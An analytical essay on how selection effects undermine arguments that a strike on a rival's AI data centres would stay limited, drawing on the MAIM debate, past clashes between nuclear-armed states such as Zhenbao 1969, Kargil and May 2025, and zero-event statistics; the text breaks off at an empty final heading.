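# Selection effects in inferring safe escalation limits from clashes that stayed limited

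## The argument from past clashes to strikes on AI facilities

States with nuclear weapons have fought each other directly a handful of times, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025, and none of them used a nuclear weapon. Strategists study these clashes for clues about the escalation threshold, the level of attack at which the attacked state would respond with a much larger war or with nuclear weapons. Writers on AI policy have recently begun to discuss whether a government might attack the data centres where a rival trains its most advanced AI systems, and anyone weighing such an attack has to guess whether the fighting would stop there. Past clashes are an obvious source of evidence, but they are an unrepresentative sample because leaders chose which fights to start and which to avoid, presumably with the danger of nuclear war in mind.

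### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Much of the current debate goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. Rivals who saw this coming would sabotage the project, and a government that expected sabotage would have little reason to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side dares a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in reply. They think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and they want governments to maintain it on purpose.

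The example escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues draw starts with espionage against an AI developer's communications, devices and buildings. The next step is covert sabotage: stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), quietly degrading its training, or making its chips fail more often. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them, and then physical, or "kinetic", attacks on the same targets. The top step is a large-scale attack on many data centres, or threats against things unrelated to AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues mark the line just below it as escalation to broader hostilities. A bounded strike is an attack meant to destroy a specific target and go no further. On this ladder, a bounded strike such as a conventional attack on one data centre is one step short of a general conflict.

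The authors do not rely heavily on that step. They call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary" and urge states to expand their cyber options to avoid such attacks. They also do not assume that a conflict would stay small. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, put data centres far from cities, and develop inspections that could help keep a conflict "confined to the disabling of AI development programs".

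Still, the physical step matters to the whole scheme, because a developer can patch its software, screen its staff and cut its machines off from outside networks. If the quieter methods stop working, only a missile strike remains. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this threat would convince anyone, mainly because the target could deter the strike. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they expect that a missile strike on a data centre would be seen as a worse provocation. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

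Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard, because MAD works through retaliation after an attack, while MAIM works by disabling a project before it matures. MAIM therefore needs neither guaranteed retaliation nor proof of who did the damage. This answers several of the objections, but I think it doesn't fully answer the one about escalation, since a government that strikes first still faces the other side's response.

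Whether striking a rival's AI facilities makes sense depends partly on how likely the strike is to start a large war. Let D be the loss a state would suffer if its rival came to dominate it, W the loss from a large war, q the chance that a strike prevents the domination, and p the chance that the strike sets off the war. If the losses add up, a state that holds back loses D, while a state that strikes has an expected loss of pW + (1 − q)D. Striking is therefore better when p < qD/W. Suppose a leader thinks domination is half as bad as a large war. If the strike has a 60% chance of working, it makes sense only if the chance of a large war is below 30%. If it has a 20% chance of working, the limit drops to 10%. A threat to strike can therefore be credible even when carrying it out would be unsafe, but leaders need an estimate of p, and past clashes are one of the few sources of evidence for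 it.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives probabilities for MAIM as a whole. For simplicity, he assumes the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that Chinese leaders will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States gets superintelligence alone. If they do expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that they will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is roughly 25%. Delaney treats the three estimates as largely independent, though he notes that Chinese leaders are less likely to strike if they expect a fierce American response. A single belief about escalation therefore affects two of his three numbers, which makes the 25% less reliable than it looks.

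Formal models do not avoid this problem. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China. It begins with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In that game, mutual sabotage is the equilibrium even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. But such a result depends on the payoffs the modeller chooses, which have to include an assumption about how bad escalation would be.

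### The argument in premises

The reasoning that would supply a reassuring value of p goes like this:

1. Nuclear pairs, meaning two rival states that both have nuclear weapons, have clashed directly several times.
2. None of those clashes led to nuclear use.
3. A bounded strike on a rival's AI facility is similar enough to those clashes for the same pattern to apply.
4. So a bounded strike on an AI facility would probably stay limited.

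None of the contributors to the MAIM debate discussed here sets out this argument in full. It is still worth stating because parts of it appear in their work and a policymaker would naturally give it when asked what happens the day after the strike.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about history, and broadly true. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and there are reasons to doubt it even before looking at any particular clash. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the target might see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended. He also notes that physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects fall far outside current norms, whereas cyberattacks are already normal. One strike might also not be enough, because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere.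 An attacker who wanted a lasting effect might have to hit many sites, or keep hitting them, which is the top step of the MAIM ladder rather than a bounded strike.

The stakes also pose a problem for the comparison. MAIM assumes that preventing a rival's lead in AI could be worth a war. If so, the state that holds the lead may think keeping it is worth a war too. Delaney gives a reason to expect more restraint, arguing that American voters care about avoiding nuclear war but not much about achieving dominance, and that an outcome in which both countries survive as great powers would satisfy most American aims. This is a sensible point about motives, but it isn't based on the record of past clashes, so it doesn't support premise 3.

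The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption, that past clashes are a fair sample of those that could have happened. Without it, the conclusion would not follow even if a data-centre strike closely resembled a past clash.

### How the participants use the record

Hendrycks and colleagues credit MAD, "in part", for the world avoiding nuclear annihilation despite serious tension between nuclear states. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and treat MAD as a success even though real conditions strained its assumptions. They use this to defend the general idea that a standoff built on threats can be stable, but they say that the comparison with MAD is a teaching device and that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI.

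Hendrycks and Khoja's closest precedent for the sabotage itself is American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. They use it to show that MAIM means stopping a project early rather than avenging an attack, and it illustrates this well. It would be poor evidence that a strike between nuclear rivals would stay limited, since Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and they do not use it that way.

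Hendrycks and Khoja also cite the American power grid, which no cyberattack has ever taken down. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly where the line is, and no rival seems willing to test it. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that a vague red line can still deter. Perhaps it can, but the absence of an attack is weak evidence of what prevented it. Rivals may have lacked the means, or a motive outside wartime. If the American threat does explain the absence of attacks, that is a problem for MAIM, whose escalation ladder includes cyberattacks on the power plants that serve data centres. Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same threat as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American AI at all.

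Delaney uses the record in the opposite way from the argument in premises. He lists fear of escalation among the reasons to think China would hold back, and notes that nuclear deterrence has held so far, "with no major direct conflicts between nuclear-armed rivals". He says he does not endorse every reason he collects, so he is reporting this one rather than defending it. Elsewhere he suggests that China would start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before an all-out war. He bases this hopeful view of containment on the idea that escalation happens in steps, not on history.

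The absence of nuclear war between rivals can therefore support two different forecasts. One is that a strike on a data centre would be contained, because past clashes show that nuclear states know how to keep a fight small. The other is that leaders would be deterred from making the strike, because those clashes were so few and minor that nuclear states must avoid hitting each other hard. The word "major" in Delaney's sentence allows both readings of the same history. The forecasts could both be right, since leaders may avoid the dangerous strikes and contain the mild ones. But in that case the record of containment covers only mild strikes, and one would need to know which kind a data-centre strike is before being reassured by it.

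### What the CNAS report recommends

The idea of striking Chinese data centres reached the general press in 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) on 27 August. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former national security official in the Obama administration. He supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already here, and works through the choices that Washington and Beijing would then face. A typical headline was The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026).

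The think tank's own summary is milder, and neither it nor the list of nine recommendations mentions bombing. One recommendation is to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Two others are to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China.

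Stokes discusses military strikes in the body of the report. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French trade site, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, reports that he calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war. A forum commenter, Hotznplotzn, repeats a line from the press coverage that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries, but could not trace it to the report. Even without that line, the coverage is enough to show that Stokes wants the government to think the option through, and that his hope of mild retaliation covers cyberattacks only. Citing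 him for the view that bombing would stay limited therefore reverses his position.

SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a warning from Hu Xijin, a prominent Chinese commentator and former chief editor of a state newspaper. He said China would answer a strike on its data centres with missiles against the American mainland, and not only against targets in the Asia-Pacific. Such threats are easy to make, and Hu does not set policy, but his warning is about a strike on China's data centres, which no past clash involved.

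### Selection effects

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when whatever determines which cases an observer sees is also related to how those cases turn out. Suppose villagers walk across a frozen lake only when the ice looks thick, and nobody has fallen through in forty crossings. Because thick ice is less likely to break, the crossings provide some evidence about the ice on days when villagers trust it, but almost none about the ice after a thaw. A newcomer who concluded from them that the ice is safe in general would be making a mistake.

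Someone who reasons from past clashes to a strike on a data centre is in the newcomer's position, with some added problems. There are far fewer than forty cases, so even a fair sample would be compatible with a serious risk. Anyone who picks out clashes because they stayed limited, and then reports that such clashes stay limited, is selecting on the outcome, which makes the argument circular. Leaders, like the villagers, enter or avoid a clash according to how they expect it to go (strategic selection). Plans that a leader considered and dropped often stay secret or unwritten, so the strikes that looked too dangerous are mostly missing from the record. A large enough nuclear war might also leave nobody to study it, so the histories that people are alive to read will tend not to contain one (observer selection).

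## What the record of clashes between nuclear-armed states contains

There is no agreed list of direct clashes between nuclear-armed states. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), a study for the American research organisation CNA, counted two: the border fighting of 1969 and the Kargil conflict of 1999. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (Clary 2025) counted three, because India and Pakistan had fought again by then. Other definitions of a clash give two, five or several thousand. Anyone who argues from the number of clashes that did not lead to nuclear war must therefore first decide what to count, and that choice affects how much the argument can show.

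### Five clashes and some disputed ones

On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers dug in on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both China and the Soviet Union claimed. The next morning they ambushed a Soviet border patrol, and 31 Soviet guards and an unknown number of Chinese died in nearly two hours of fighting. On 15 March the two sides fought over the island again for nine hours. Gerson reports that China sent about 2,000 men and that the Soviets used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers and fired about 10,000 artillery rounds. The toll is very uncertain. The scholar Thomas Robinson put casualties at 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese in one publication and 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese in another. More battles followed along the border, the Soviet Union hinted that it might use nuclear weapons, and China agreed to talks that September.

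The Kargil conflict began in the spring of 1999, when Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. Pakistan at first described the soldiers as Kashmiri militants. India attacked the positions with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. India put its own dead at 527, and estimates of Pakistani deaths range from about 400 to several thousand. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure.

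In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Indian jets then bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. India claimed to have killed many militants, and Pakistan denied that anyone had died. The day after the bombing, Pakistan sent its own jets, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. The worst confirmed loss in the air fighting came when Indian air defences accidentally shot down an Indian helicopter. Pakistan returned the pilot two days after his capture, and there were no more air strikes in that crisis.

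The Galwan clash of June 2020 was a night-time brawl between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their disputed Himalayan border. India reported 20 of its soldiers dead, and China later acknowledged four deaths on its side. Nobody used a firearm, and Clary notes that most of the dead died from blows, falls or the cold. Commanders negotiated a pullback at the site within weeks, though the wider standoff lasted for years.

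On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist meadow in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it struck nine sites it linked to militant groups. The two countries then fought with drones, missiles and artillery for four days, and on the last night India hit at least eleven military sites, including several airbases. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died. The United States helped to arrange a ceasefire on 10 May. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call the fighting the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil.

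Gerson's count and Clary's both omit the longest clash. Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea for two years in the early 1950s, when both countries already had nuclear weapons (Arbitter, 2020, *Book Review*). *Keeping the Adversary’s Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) quotes American intelligence memos from 1951 and 1952 that describe a "de facto air war". The CIA estimated that as many as 30,000 Russians took part, with more than 150 aircraft flying daily combat missions.

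Other possible cases are smaller or more doubtful. Four Chinese died in January 1968 in a skirmish with Soviet forces on Qiliqin, another river island. Israeli pilots shot down Soviet-flown fighters over Egypt in 1970. This case counts only if Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, already had them. American forces killed Russian mercenaries in Syria in 2018, but this was a clash between nuclear-armed states only if mercenaries count as Russian forces.

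### How the rule changes the count

| Rule for inclusion | Clashes that qualify | Count |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 combatants died | Kargil, on the higher estimates | 0 or 1 |
| Aircraft or missiles hit the rival's undisputed territory | 2019, 2025 | 2 |
| Serious, deadly fighting, as Clary judges it | 1969, 1999, 2025 | 3 |
| Both sides had well-established nuclear arsenals | 2019, 2020, 2025 | 3 |
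| Regular forces fired on each other | Korea, 1969, 1999, 2019, 2025 | 5 |
| Forces of one side killed a member of the other's | Korea, 1968, 1969, 1999, 2020, 2025 and many exchanges across the Line of Control | Dozens |
| Any border incident | All of these and the Sino-Soviet scuffles of the 1960s | Thousands |

A missile strike on a data centre would hit a rival's undisputed territory, and only two past clashes share that feature. Both were between India and Pakistan and followed a terrorist attack. India's opening strikes each time were on what it called militant camps, and in 2025 it deliberately avoided hitting Pakistan's armed forces on the first night. Pakistan could therefore to some extent treat the strikes as an attack on someone else, which a government could not do if its most valuable computers had just been destroyed.

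The loosest rule for counting clashes produces the most cases but the least information about escalation. China accused the Soviet Union of 4,189 border incidents between October 1964 and March 1969, a figure that at least one historian considers exaggerated. Gerson describes most such confrontations as little more than shouting and fistfights, with occasional use of clubs or fire hoses. Incidents this minor were unlikely to lead to nuclear war, so they are a poor guide to what would follow a cruise missile strike. Firing across the Line of Control is only slightly more informative. Indian troops were involved in another exchange of small-arms fire there in July 2026, which Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir* reported as a local security story.

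A nuclear pair is also hard to define. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than a year before the Korean War began. China had been a nuclear state for five years in 1969, but Gerson finds that its leaders did not trust their small arsenal to deter a Soviet attack. They relied instead on the threat of a long conventional war against an invader. The United States and China both have large arsenals today, and counting only clashes in which both sides had arsenals that large would exclude most of the older cases.

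The same events can appear in the record as containment or as escalation, depending on how the compiler divides them into cases. Robinson's 1972 article *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* concludes that China started the fight at Zhenbao on 2 March and the Soviet Union started the one two weeks later. The first was an ambush involving only local forces, while the second involved several thousand regular troops with heavy equipment, including tanks and rocket artillery. Zhenbao is a clash that stayed limited if the two fights are counted as one case, but if the ambush is counted separately, it is a small attack that led to a much larger battle.

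### Selecting on the outcome

Historians classify a clash as limited only after it ends, so a list of limited clashes can't show how often clashes stay limited. If Soviet leaders had bombed China's nuclear sites in 1969, as they hinted they might, the Zhenbao ambush would now be known as the start of a major war and would not be on the list.

*Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney 1996) examines how choosing cases that share an outcome distorts what researchers learn about causes as well as frequencies. Researchers often choose cases this way so that they can study the outcome closely, and one of the paper's examples is research on "serious crises of deterrence that stop short of all-out war".

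In a hypothetical set of 20 attacks on nuclear-armed rivals, ten are mild and ten are severe. One of the mild attacks and five of the severe ones lead to a large war, so the severe attacks are five times as likely to do so. If the six attacks that led to war are removed, nine mild attacks and five severe ones remain. All of them stayed limited, so severity seems to make no difference.

Collier and Mahoney illustrate this selection effect with hypothetical data. Across all the cases, the outcome rises by 0.77 points for every one-point rise in the cause. When they keep only the cases with an outcome of 120 or more on a scale that runs to 200, the figure falls to 0.18, because the only weak-cause cases left are those where something else raised the outcome. A list of limited clashes keeps only the low outcomes, which also weakens the apparent effect. The severe attacks on the list are those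 where something else, such as a cautious leader or luck, kept the fighting limited. With several causes, the bias can occasionally go the other way, but the usual error is to underestimate how much provocation matters, which is the worse mistake for someone planning a strike.

Collier and Mahoney argue that studying each clash in more depth doesn't remove the bias, since knowing more about an unrepresentative case doesn't make it representative. Their point applies to much work on South Asia. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from a British security think tank, attributes the end of such crises to "mutual confidence", meaning that each side trusts the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat or go nuclear. This explanation is plausible and fits the crises that BASIC examines, but all of them ended without nuclear use. Testing it would require at least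 one crisis in which nuclear weapons were used, to see whether the confidence was missing there.

To compare clashes that stayed limited with clashes that escalated, researchers could include wars between states without nuclear weapons, many of which grew out of small clashes. Collier and Mahoney are wary of widening a comparison in this way because it may mix cases whose outcomes have different causes. Leaders who don't have to fear nuclear attack may escalate for reasons that would not persuade leaders who do. Collier and Mahoney accept that a narrower set of cases is sometimes better, even if it leaves some selection bias.

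### Defining cases by how they began

To reduce this selection effect, a researcher can choose cases by how they began, including every occasion on which one nuclear state attacked another and recording what followed. The number of cases that led to nuclear use would still be zero, because no nuclear war has been left out. But the argument would be less circular, and the record would also show smaller kinds of escalation.

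At least four attacks between nuclear states seem to have been intended as limited strikes. China's leaders meant the 1969 ambush as a single lesson to the Soviet Union, and Gerson quotes the premier, Zhou Enlai, telling the regional commander that they did not want to expand the fighting. India raided militant positions across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed Balakot in 2019 and struck the nine sites on 7 May 2025. A spokesperson called the 2025 operation "focused, measured, and non-escalatory in nature".

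Pakistan denied the 2016 raid had taken place and did not openly retaliate. The other three attacks led to armed retaliation, and in 1969 and 2025 the fighting grew well beyond the initial attack. Clary thinks the 2025 conflict could have ended on its first day, since India had hit its targets and Pakistan had apparently shot down several Indian aircraft. Pakistan's leaders seem to have decided that this was not enough to deter another attack.

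The claim that a strike on a data centre "would stay limited" may mean that it would not start a nuclear war, or that the rival would not retaliate. These few cases offer some support for the first meaning and very little for the second.

*Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) defines cases by how they begin, on a much larger scale. It analyses all 300 international crises between 1963 and 2019 in an extended version of the International Crisis Behavior dataset. A state enters a crisis when it faces a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond and sees a higher chance of military hostilities. None of these conditions depends on how the crisis ends, so the data include both the Cod Wars, in which Britain and Iceland quarrelled over fishing, and Russia's 2008 war with Georgia.

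For each crisis, Beardsley and colleagues record the challenger's first act, the defender's response and the challenger's reply, and code each as violent or non-violent. They then test 18 predictions about when states avoid violence, and confirm five. For example, defenders are more likely to answer a non-violent challenge without violence when the challenger spends heavily on its military or has many allies. The researchers are not surprised that most predictions failed, because three moves with two options each make eight possible sequences, and even 300 crises are spread thinly across them. Such predictions would be much harder to test with a list of five clashes.

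They advise that states can best avoid unwanted escalation when they act without violence and the stakes are fairly low. A missile strike on a rival's leading AI project would be violent and high-stakes. The comparison is loose, however, because most of the 300 crises involved at least one state without nuclear weapons, and the coding treats a skirmish and an invasion alike as violence. The period covered also leaves out Korea, Galwan and May 2025. The dataset gives a fair view of how crises in general develop, but it contains no nuclear wars and doesn't show why leaders began these crises and avoided others.

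### Fighting that governments hid

Korea is missing from many lists partly because the Soviet Union hid its pilots' role in the air war and American officials, who knew about it, also kept it secret. The public learned of it only when former Soviet pilots gave interviews and archives opened in the early 1990s. The American intelligence documents came out later.

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) that rivals cooperate to conceal fighting when they see an acute danger of unintended escalation. In a review of Carson's later book, *Secret Wars*, Winter-Levy explains that secrecy protects leaders from domestic pressure to hit back and signals to the enemy that the other side wants to keep the war contained. Carson traces the pattern from the First World War to the American occupation of Iraq and finds that other major powers almost always detect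 the covert intervention. The intervention stays secret from the public and, for decades, from the scholars who compile lists of clashes.

The omission of secret clashes probably makes the known record look more dangerous than the full one. A secret clash that grew into a major war would not stay secret, so those that remain hidden were probably contained. This supports the reassuring argument, but secrecy itself may have contained the fighting, and a strike that destroys a large building in a rival's country is hard to conceal. Winter-Levy notes that commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators have made covert action harder to hide in general. The hidden cases are a better guide to the lower steps of the MAIM ladder, such as quiet sabotage of a training run, where the victim could choose to say nothing.

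Denying an attack can also make matters worse. Pakistan appears to have sent drones against India on the night of 7 May 2025, but its military spokesmen denied any such attack until the last night of the conflict. When India hit back at air defence sites on the morning of 8 May, Pakistanis who believed the government saw a second unprovoked attack. Clary reports that some members of the Pakistani elite complained in private that the country should already have retaliated. The denial had therefore increased the pressure on the government to attack again.

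A hidden clash can be forgotten even after it is disclosed. American and Soviet pilots fought each other in jets over Korea more than 70 years ago, but Rabia Akhtar's *Escalation Gone Meta* (Belfer Center, 2025) calls the air battle of 7 May 2025 the first dogfight of the jet age between two nuclear-armed states.

### The most violent clash so far is not a limit

The worst clash on the list is not a safe limit for states to approach, as the history of India and Pakistan shows. South Asian Voices (2025) traces how India's responses to terrorist attacks have grown, from a large mobilisation in 2001 to raids across the Line of Control in 2016, an airstrike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and a much wider campaign in 2025. An analyst could have said after Kargil that neither country would bomb the other outside Kashmir, and after Balakot that neither would fire missiles at the other's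 airbases. The first claim was true until 2019 and the second until 2025.

Clary treats 2019 as the first time that one nuclear state used air power on another's territory. He lists several firsts for 2025: India used cruise missiles against Pakistan, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India, and the two countries attacked each other with drones on a scale they never had before. India's strikes on 7 May reached deeper into Pakistani Punjab than any since the war of 1971, when neither country had nuclear weapons.

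Each of these clashes shows that the escalation threshold was above the level of force used on that occasion, but not how far above. The threshold may also have changed between clashes, since it depends on who is in power, what they have promised their public and what they expect the enemy to do next.

One of the two main readings of the trend is that India and Pakistan have learned to control escalation. Clary finds a good deal of support for this in 2025. India avoided military targets at first, then presented its drone strikes as a reply of the same kind and intensity as Pakistan's. Both sides made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. They sometimes surprised each other, but Clary thinks neither escalated several steps further than it meant to. South Asian Voices adds that both governments believe their crises will not go nuclear, and links this to the stability-instability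 paradox, the idea that states feel freer to fight small wars when nuclear weapons make large ones unlikely.

Akhtar is more worried. She sees an "alarming normalization" of limited attacks and thinks the short distances and high alert levels leave virtually no room to contain a conflict once it crosses a threshold. Her account is close to Pakistan's on several disputed points, including who was behind the April attack, but her concern about escalation doesn't depend on them. Clary, who is more sceptical of Pakistan's claims, also expects crises between India and Pakistan to keep getting more severe.

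The last two days of the fighting give more reason to worry about escalation than the peaceful ending suggests. On 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, American officials received intelligence that alarmed them, and Vice President J.D. Vance phoned India's prime minister to warn of a "high probability for dramatic escalation". That night India hit an airbase near Islamabad, in the same military complex as the offices that plan Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons, though more than a kilometre from them. The next morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the nuclear arsenal, but three hours later the defence minister said none was scheduled. Clary thinks India was still several steps short of attacking nuclear facilities, but says the evidence is too thin to tell whether Pakistan understood it that way.

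Both readings could be right. The two governments may aim carefully in every crisis and still start each one from a higher level than the last. The outcome doesn't settle the matter, because a well-controlled conflict and a lucky one would both have ended in a ceasefire. The participants also disagree about what happened. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets, Akhtar gives five, NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* gives four, and India had confirmed none when Clary wrote later that month. Each government declared victory, and if both believe they won by escalating, both have a reason to do it again. Pervaiz (2026), in *One Year After Pahalgam*, examines how such differences between the two countries' accounts could affect the next crisis.

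The way the conflict ended also makes it hard to apply to AI. Clary gives the United States a major role in the final hours, when its secretary of state passed messages between the two governments. Other countries tried to help, but none seems to have been as effective. In a conflict over American or Chinese data centres, the United States would be a combatant, so it could not act as a neutral go-between.

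## How much a small record without a nuclear war can show

Suppose that past clashes between pairs of nuclear-armed states are a fair sample of all possible clashes, that they are independent, and that each carries the same chance p of nuclear use. These assumptions favor a reassuring reading of the record. Even then, a handful of clashes without nuclear use is compatible with a risk that few leaders would knowingly accept.

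### The highest risk that fits the record

If the chance of nuclear use in one clash is p, the chance of getting through n clashes without it is (1 − p)^n. Steward, in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence*, applies this to the three crises in which he thinks nuclear war was a credible danger: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and Kargil. If each had carried a 10% risk, the chance of all three ending without nuclear war would still have been about 70%, so their outcomes are weak evidence against a risk that high.

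To find the highest risk that fits the record, statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean run (one with no nuclear use) became surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 39% for six clashes, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty. It is 45% for the five clashes in which regular forces of two nuclear states fired on each other (Korea, 1969, 1999, 2019 and 2025). Lowering it to 1% would take 299 clashes without a nuclear war. At the rate of five in about 75 years, the 299th is more than 4,000 years away.

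A bound of 26% means that if the risk were any higher, ten clashes in a row without nuclear use would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It doesn't mean that the risk is 26%, or probably close to it, and a risk of one in a million fits the same record even better. The record does count against very high risks, because if half of all clashes led to nuclear use, the chance of ten without it would be about one in a thousand. It is therefore hard to reconcile with the belief that a clash between nuclear states will probably go nuclear, but not with the belief that one in ten will.

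*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) describes a shortcut that doctors use for this calculation. Under this "rule of three", if none of n patients has had a complication, one can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 3/n. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. In the published series that Eypasch checked, no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, that record was compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

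The rule of three works well for more than about 30 cases. With 20 cases it gives an upper limit of 15%, close to the exact 14%, but with six it gives 50%, when the exact figure is 39%. There have been too few clashes between nuclear-armed states for the rule to be accurate.

### Best guesses and priors

A leader weighing a strike needs a best guess of the risk as well as a worst-case upper bound. When an event has not occurred in n trials, Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest an estimate of 2/(5n) rather than the observed frequency of zero, which would imply no risk. Their formula approximates the estimate with the smallest possible maximum expected error. For ten clashes without a nuclear war, it gives a risk of 4% per clash.

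Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, which describes how likely each value of p seemed before anyone looked at the clashes, and then update it. They often choose a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), because it is easy to interpret as having already seen a + b clashes, of which a led to nuclear use. After n more clashes without nuclear use, the average estimate of the risk is a/(a + b + n).

Laplace's rule treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which means setting a and b to 1. Ten clean clashes then give an estimate of 1/12, or about 8%. Jeffreys' prior gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 by setting both a and b to 0.5, which lowers the estimate to 0.5/11, or about 4.5%.

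| Clean clashes | Upper 95% bound | Laplace's rule | Mean under Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 25% | 17% |
| 6 | 39% | 13% | 7% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Both priors are supposed to express ignorance, yet one gives nearly twice the risk of the other. In most statistical problems the data would soon outweigh the prior, and the difference would hardly matter. But this record contains no nuclear wars, so the numerator is just a, the imaginary count the analyst started with. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, calculate that with ten cases and no events, supposedly neutral priors can put the upper 95% limit anywhere from almost zero to 24%, and they conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective.

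They also point out that these neutral priors put half their weight on risks above 50%, a view hardly anyone holds. In the nuclear case, that would mean thinking, before looking at any history, that there is an even chance that most clashes between nuclear states go nuclear. A defender of a strong low-risk prior can fairly object that a leader who uses nuclear weapons against a nuclear rival may lose whole cities in reply, and usually has many other ways to hit back. Those are good reasons to expect restraint, and they don't depend on the record of clashes.

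The defender can also argue that exaggerating a risk isn't always cautious. Winkler and his co-authors became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the rate of false positives at up to 3 in 13,000. That cautious figure overstated the test's error rate and so understated the chance that she had the disorder, putting it at 1.8%. A fuller analysis, which drew on what medical experts knew about the test, gave 5.3%.

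Winkler and colleagues therefore advise people to be candid instead of conservative, and to use everything they know. This advice applies when a leader compares striking with holding back, where the expected loss from war is p multiplied by the damage. If the feared war is nuclear, the right p to use is the leader's average estimate, not the highest value that fits the record.

Ten clashes without a nuclear war barely change a strong prior. An optimist who starts with Beta(1, 999), a risk of one in 1,000 per clash, moves to one in 1,010. A pessimist who starts with Beta(1, 3), a risk of one in four, moves to one in 14. After the same history, their estimates still differ by a factor of about 70. The optimist may well be right, but the optimism comes from a theory about how leaders behave.

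The source of the prior also matters. *The Role of Informative Priors* gives the example of a new dye for X-ray scans, which 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. Under the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 1.8%. Doctors who expect the new dye to resemble the old one, which harmed about 15 in every 10,000 patients, estimate the risk at 0.02%. They can defend that figure because they have long experience with the old dye. Analysts of nuclear clashes have no similar basis for a prior, because there is no earlier kind of nuclear clash with a known rate of nuclear use.

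The theory of restraint also has to fit the strike in question. A low-risk prior that suits a fight over a river island may not suit a fight over the lead in AI.

### How published estimates deal with the missing wars

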